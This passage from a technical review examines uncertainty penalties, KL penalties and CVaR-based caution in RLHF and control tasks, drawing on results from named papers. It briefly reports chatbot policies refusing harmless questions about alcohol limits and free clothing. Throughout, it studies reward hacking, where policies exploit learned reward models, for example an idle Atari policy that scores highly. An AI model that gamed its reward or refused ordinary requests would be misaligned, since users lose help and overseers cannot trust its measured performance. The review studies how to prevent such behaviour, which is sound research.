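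Policies trained without pessimism can also give bland or evasive answers. In examples from the end of training, Sun and colleagues' policy with an ordinary reward model scolded users who asked how much alcohol they could drink per day or how to get clothes for free. The policy with the uncertainty penalty answered both questions. In these cases, the unpenalised reward had evidently come to favour refusals, and the penalty made the policy more helpful.

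Reference responses can reduce over-pessimism by giving the policy a safe direction in which to improve. AdvPO measures uncertainty relative to the references, so it penalizes the policy little for moving towards them. This works only if the references are good. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's smaller gains on dialogue to the uneven quality of the dialogue references.

Caution can also be introduced earlier, during offline training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, found more reward hacking after more conservative offline training, although they tested only three settings.

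### Uncertainty penalties and KL penalties

Developers can already be cautious simply by increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. An uncertainty penalty is worth the extra effort only if it permits useful changes that a stronger KL penalty would prevent.

An uncertainty penalty can in principle add something to a KL penalty, because KL divergence measures distance from the original policy, while uncertainty should reflect distance from the comparisons that trained the reward model. For example, a new style of answer that raters have compared many times is far from the original policy, but its reward is not very uncertain.

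Coste and colleagues' PPO results support this. Without any KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its policy then improved much less. With a coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles remained stable even when training was extended from 3,000 steps to 10,000. On summaries, Zhai and colleagues likewise reached a higher gold score with less drift than standard RLHF did, although their method also changed the reward model and the form of the KL penalty.

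Banerjee and Gopalan's result suggests the opposite, since their cautious policies drifted as far as the ordinary ones but gained much less. Their rule may have moved the policies toward responses on which the ten heads agreed, whether or not those responses were much better.

### Tuning the penalty on the gold reward model

In most of these experiments, researchers could see the gold score while choosing their settings. Coste and colleagues used the λ that gave the best results in best-of-n, and for their main PPO comparison they chose the KL coefficient with the best final performance for each method. With noisy labels, that coefficient was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods. Picking the best of several results favours the method with more settings to try, because of the optimizer's curse.

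This probably did not cause the whole effect. They found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, and using the minimum, which has no λ, gave most of the penalty's gain in PPO with the smallest reward models.

A developer without a gold model would need fresh human judgments instead. Distinguishing a policy that wins 56% of comparisons from one that wins 63%, at two standard errors, takes about 400 judgments of each policy, which is practical for a few settings. Distinguishing win rates of 57.8% and 58.3%, as in best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, would take nearly 80,000 judgments of each. The right penalty also depends on the policy's current responses, so a value chosen early in training may be wrong later.

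Theory can give a value for the penalty λ without tuning, but that value may be far from what works. The entropic formula with a shared β gives λ = 1/(2β), which is 50 for a KL coefficient of 0.01. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5, a hundredth of that, in their win-rate tests.

### Judges and small policies

An experiment favours uncertainty estimates if the gold model also supplies the labels. Those labels contain none of the systematic mistakes that human raters make and that every ensemble member would learn, so the experiment doesn't test penalties against such mistakes.

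Other judges have different weaknesses. Sun and colleagues split their preference data in half, then trained the reward model on one half and the judge on the other. This can expose errors specific to one half, but not biases shared by both. For question answering, Zhai and colleagues used a judge with 3 billion parameters, while their policy and reward models had 7 billion. They relied on the judge's larger training set to make it the better model.

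The policies were also small by current standards, ranging from GPT-2 to 7 billion parameters, and their failures were often crude. Yang and colleagues print one overoptimised response that degenerates into repeating that companies should "ensure quality and quality". The learned reward model scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9. Independent reward models may well disagree about such text because it is unlike anything in their training data. A stronger policy could find errors that look much more like good answers, and there is less reason to expect reward models to disagree about those.

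Even in these small experiments, a stable gold score did not guarantee a correct answer. When Coste and colleagues asked their policies for the airport closest to Seattle, all four responses produced using a cautious rule for selection or training named the right airport, but they gave distances of about 11, 24, 43 and 70 miles.

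## Evidence from control agents

For an agent in a grid world or a simulated robot, the reward can often be written as a weighted sum of a few features. MCMC over the weights is then practical, and researchers usually know the true reward because they chose it. Control agents are therefore a good test of policy-level caution, which applies each sampled reward function to everything the agent does.

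### Bounds from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The Bayesian version assumes that a demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes errs. Under a reward function R, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(c · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and b runs over all available actions. The constant c expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and at a very large c they never make a mistake.

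Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the resulting posterior to bound how much worse a policy could be than the best one:

1. Start with feature weights whose absolute values sum to 1. This fixes the scale of the reward, which would otherwise make the size of any loss arbitrary.
2. Propose a small change to the weights, and solve the task under the new reward to find Q.
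3. Accept or reject the change according to the ratio of posterior probabilities. Repeat 10,000 times, discard the first 100 samples and keep every 20th after that.
4. For each reward function kept, calculate the policy's loss, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return.
5. Sort the losses and read off the value at risk, moving a few places towards the worst loss to allow for the limited number of samples.

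This leaves about 495 samples. The rule uses the 18th largest loss for a tail level of 5% and the second largest for 1%. The 1% bound therefore depends on a couple of samples even when there is enough compute to run MCMC.

In 200 random grid worlds with eight types of terrain, the 5% bound was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time, and the 1% bound was in every case. The 5% bound tightened from about 0.94 with one demonstration to 0.13 with nine. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

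These conditions were favourable because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and the demonstrator never made a mistake. When they made the demonstrator act at random in 20% of steps, the bounds often fell below the true loss at c = 50, because the sampler treated mistakes as deliberate choices. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Setting c too high is a model error, so running the chain for longer would not have helped.

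The bounds also held less often for some policies than for others. Brown and Niekum took the truly optimal policy and replaced its action with a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, accuracy fell as the number of mistakes grew, except at the 1% tail level, but accuracy stayed above 95% with nine demonstrations.

A simulated driving task shows why the posterior probabilities matter. After a single demonstration of careful driving, Brown and Niekum compared three policies:

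| Policy | Collisions | Bound on loss, 5% tail | Bound on loss, any weights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The bound in the last column covers every possible set of weights, however implausible. The safe driver ranks last under this bound because its choice of lane differs most from the demonstration's.

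### Balancing the mean and the tail

Brown and colleagues used the posterior to choose a policy as well as to judge one. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), solves

maximise over π: λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR(ψ(π, R)),

where ψ(π, R) is the policy's expected return under reward function R. With λ = 1 the agent maximises the posterior mean, and with λ = 0 it maximises only CVaR.

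To turn this into a linear program, BROIL describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return under each reward function is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula adds only a threshold and one shortfall per reward sample, which both enter the objective linearly.

In this invented example, a delivery robot starts at a depot and crosses either a field or a road, where the trip ends. The posterior contains three hypotheses about the reward for each crossing:

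| | Probability | Field | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 60% | 4 | 2 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 6 | −4 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 10% | −4 | 2 |

If the robot takes the field on a fraction f of its trips, its expected returns under the three hypotheses are 2 + 2f, −4 + 10f and 2 − 6f. At a tail level of 20%, three objectives give three different policies:

| Objective | Trips through the field | Mean | CVaR at 20% | Worst case |
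|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (λ = 1) | 100% | 3.8 | 0 | −4 |
| CVaR (λ = 0) | 75% | 2.9 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Best worst case | 37.5% | 1.55 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At f = 75%, the returns are 3.5, 3.5 and −2.5. The best threshold is 3.5 and the average shortfall is 10% of 6, or 0.6, so CVaR is 3.5 − 0.6/0.2 = 0.5. The last objective, max-min, doesn't account for hypothesis 3 having a probability of only 10%, and guarding against that hypothesis reduces the mean return by more than half.

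For λ between 0 and 1, the robot takes the field route on 75% of trips if λ is below about 0.36 and on every trip if λ is above it. A small change in λ around that value can therefore change behaviour abruptly. Mixing the two routes also protects only the average over many trips, because on any one trip the robot faces the full risk of the route it takes.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory that must decide when to replace ageing machine parts, and they used 2,000 sampled reward functions and a 1% tail. The policy that maximised the mean never replaced anything. With λ = 0, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR while slightly reducing expected return.

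The researchers also compared BROIL with a max-min method and a risk-neutral method in a grid world. The single demonstration avoided red cells but left the exact size of their penalty unclear. BROIL did better than both other methods on expected return and CVaR. The researchers measured both on the posterior samples BROIL had used for optimisation, not on a true reward, so this result mostly shows that the optimisation worked. The other two methods also try to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which made their policies partly random.

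BROIL's behaviour also depended on which quantity's CVaR it maximised. When it maximised the CVaR of its own return, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry penalties and a long detour crosses many of them. It avoided red cells completely when it maximised the CVaR of its advantage over the demonstrator. The second objective resembles AdvPO's use of reference responses, since both measure risk relative to behaviour people have already approved.

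### Policy gradients for larger tasks

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements with a version called PG-BROIL. At each update, the agent runs its current policy and scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward function. It then finds the CVaR threshold and gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy does badly. This takes more computation than ordinary policy-gradient training but no more experience.

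In three tasks, the researchers specified the distribution over rewards themselves. In one, a robot could cross a grey area worth +5 on average but with a 5% chance of being worth −500. As λ fell, the robot went from driving straight through the area to avoiding it almost entirely. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy had a lower mean and CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Replacing CVaR with entropic risk, which has a smoother gradient, gave similar results.

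Javed and colleagues then learned rewards from a few comparisons. They sampled the posterior with Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They used three comparisons for a robot that had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and five for a robot arm that had to reach a target. None of the five showed the arm entering a region of unknown value.

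| Training objective | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows use the same posterior, so they isolate the effect of caution better than most language-model experiments. The arm's result is easier to interpret. The comparisons contained no information about the unknown region, and the sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1. Their mean happened to be positive, so an agent that maximised the mean entered it. The sampler had kept the prior's spread for a feature that never varied in the data, and the CVaR agent used that spread. An ensemble trained with weight decay might have shown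 no disagreement about that region.

The rubbish result may partly be due to PG-BROIL providing a clearer signal to learn from. The mean reward gave similar weight to collecting rubbish and to staying in the white area. All the rubbish was in the white area, so a perfect optimiser of the mean reward would have collected it too. The researchers report the λ that worked best, which was 0.8 for this task, so most of the weight was on the mean.

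In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL won by 23.9 points on average after three comparisons, while no other method averaged above 1.7. The researchers chose the reward's three features by hand: hitting the opponent, getting hit, and keeping away. The mean reward strongly favoured landing hits and did not account for the risk of getting hit.

Another baseline applied CVaR to the variation between trajectories under a single learned reward. It collected only 1.1 pieces of rubbish, and the arm spent only 4.6 steps at its target, so caution about random outcomes did not make up for the lack of caution about the reward.

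### Learned features in Atari games

Bayesian REX was designed for tasks where nobody supplies the features. It starts from ranked demonstrations:

1. Train a network on the screen images to predict actions, future states, elapsed time and the rankings. This yields 64 features.
2. Freeze the features, and add them up over each demonstration.
3. Run MCMC over the 64 weights of a linear reward, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood.
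4. Average a new policy's summed features over 100 games, and multiply them by every sampled weight vector. This gives the policy's expected return under each reward function.

With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training for each sample.

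Brown and colleagues tested whether they could use the 5% quantile of return to detect a policy that exploits the learned reward. The policy they tested took no actions, which in some games kept the agent alive until the emulator stopped after almost 100,000 steps. The table compares this policy with one trained partly on the real score.

| Game | Doing nothing: mean | Doing nothing: 5% quantile | Partly trained: mean | Partly trained: 5% quantile |
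|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

The policy that does nothing scored zero in every game. The mean predicted return ranked it above the partly trained policy in three games, and the quantile corrected the order in two of them, Beam Rider and Breakout. In Seaquest, both the mean and the quantile were badly wrong. The predicted mean reward per step was about 0.025 for both policies, but the idle game lasted 44 times as long, so its predicted total was much higher. Nearly all the sampled reward functions shared this error, so the quantile did not reveal it either.

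Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing in Seaquest lowered that policy's 5% quantile from 842.5 to −578.2. The features therefore distinguished idling from playing, but the original comparisons had not used the difference. It would be a worse problem if shooting enemies and merely flying around produced the same average features, because every weight vector would then give them the same return. The posterior would contain no uncertainty about which was better, regardless of the number of samples or comparisons.

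The lower quantile can also be too pessimistic. In Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable reward function scored 401, although the best demonstration had scored 32. The trained policy's 5% quantile was −370.2, far below that of a policy that does nothing. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from each policy, the quantile was 289.1 for the trained policy and −13.5 for the one that does nothing. As with chatbots, adding a few well-chosen labels helped more than changing the risk measure could have.

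Optimising a policy against the learned reward caused a different error. In the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the learned reward had a higher 5% quantile than one trained on the real score (38.1 against 19.5), but it scored much lower (649 against 2,135). The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern, though a single pair of policies can't show how common it is.

Brown and colleagues also calculated the 5% quantiles with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout on the last layer. Counting how often each method ranked two pairs of policies correctly gives this comparison:

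| Method | Ranked the partly trained policy above doing nothing | Ranked it above a barely trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| MCMC over a linear head | 4 of 5 games | 5 of 5 games |
| Ensemble of five | 5 of 5 games | 2 of 5 games |
| Dropout | 2 of 5 games | 5 of 5 games |

The ensemble was the best at rejecting an idle policy but often rejected a good one too. Dropout rejected good policies less often but was worse at rejecting idle ones. In Breakout, the idle game lasted 7,000 steps for MCMC but almost 100,000 for the other two methods, so MCMC had an easier test. The ensemble's quantile also mixed disagreement between networks with variation between individual games, whereas the MCMC quantile covered only uncertainty about the reward.

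### A distributional reward model with CVaR

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents UA-PbRL, a method for a fixed set of comparisons in which some trajectories appear much less often than others. A network first summarises each trajectory's wins and losses as a Beta distribution, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. The method uses this distribution as a prior when estimating the trajectory's reward. A second network then predicts a mean and a spread for the reward at every step. The agent learns the distribution of its total return and maximises that distribution's CVaR.

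The tail of this distribution combines randomness in the environment with the predicted spread of the rewards, and doesn't consist of complete reward functions. The agent draws a new reward at each step when it adds up returns, so errors partly cancel. Suppose each of 100 steps has a reward with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 10 and its CVaR at 5% is about 21 below the mean. If one uncertain weight affects every step equally, the standard deviation is 100 and the CVaR is about 206 below the mean. UA-PbRL's tail would greatly understate the risk from such a shared error.

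The most useful comparison for judging caution keeps the reward model the same and changes only the objective. In two simulated robot tasks, each with a risky region where movement was noisy, the results were:

| Task and objective | Average true return | Average of the worst tenth of episodes | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Ant, CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
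| Swimmer, mean | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| Swimmer, CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

The CVaR objective lowered the average return but improved the worst episodes by more. Replacing the learned prior with a uniform one made the Ant's worst episodes worse, at −2,577, so the learned prior, which was meant to account for scarce comparisons, also helped.

These experiments can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The risky regions had noisier movement and produced more varied trajectories, each of which received fewer comparisons. The artificial raters also considered the number of risky steps when choosing between trajectories. An agent could therefore have avoided these regions for any of these three reasons. The average over the worst episodes measures only the variation in outcomes under the true reward.

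### Ensemble penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour. Many methods learn an ensemble of models that predict the next state, train the agent on their predictions, and subtract a penalty from the reward where the models disagree. The models' errors mainly concern the environment's dynamics rather than people's preferences, but the agent can exploit them in the same way.

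In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well such penalties tracked the true prediction error. They used data from other policies and, as a harder test, trajectories from policies that had learned to exploit the model. To get these trajectories, they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator.

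| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the true error. For the two better penalties, they are much higher than the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for language reward models. But in HalfCheetah, the correlation dropped on the trajectories where a cautious agent would rely on the penalty. In Hopper, the correlation for the ensemble's standard deviation did not drop in this way, so optimisation doesn't always lower the correlation.

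Correct ranking again did not guarantee correct scale. The largest-noise penalty had a rank correlation of 0.78 on HalfCheetah data from other policies but a linear correlation of only 0.55, partly because many of its values clustered near the maximum. Lu and colleagues also found that a good penalty can be low far from the training data if the model still predicts well there. This is desirable because a penalty based on distance alone would discourage safe new behaviour. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) reports well-calibrated uncertainty from a similar ensemble, so these ensembles do not always estimate uncertainty poorly.

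An agent can also misuse a good ensemble by applying caution at the wrong stage. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) study ensembles that estimate Q, the long-run value of an action. Each update moves an estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Many methods first combine the members' estimates into one pessimistic value, then train every member towards it. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, this can turn the intended penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

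This happens because changing one state's value also changes others through the network. Suppose the members' errors have a standard deviation of 1 in state A and 3 in state B, and raising B's target by 1 lowers A's value by 0.5. With a shared target, the penalty in B raises A's value, so A's total penalty is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and the agent overvalues A because it is uncertain about B. If each member instead follows its own target and the two errors are independent, A's standard deviation is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, and the penalty is positive.

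Shared targets produced such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems. An alternative method keeps the ensemble members fully separate and subtracts the standard deviation only when choosing actions. On difficult maze tasks, it did much better than the leading methods of the time, and better than ensembles that shared parts of their networks. The same principle applies to a policy's risk across reward functions.

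### What carries over to language models

The control studies use many more posterior samples than the language-model experiments. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, 100 fall in the 5% tail. The control studies also score the entire policy with each sample, which few of the language-model experiments did.

But most of these tasks have only a few features, and the true reward is usually among the hypotheses. The rubbish collector's reward had three features, which covered everything that mattered in the task. Without an indicator for the unknown region, every sampled reward function would have left that region out, and nothing would have led the robot arm to avoid it. The Atari experiments are more similar to language models because their features were learned, and they also produced the clearest failures.

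The Bayesian REX calculation would be feasible for a language model. Developers could average the reward model's final embeddings over a policy's responses to many prompts, then subtract the average embedding of reference responses to the same prompts so that the arbitrary constants cancel. Multiplying the difference by each of 100,000 sampled heads would put 5,000 samples in the 5% tail. The tail would reflect uncertainty about how to weigh the features, but not about what the features leave out.
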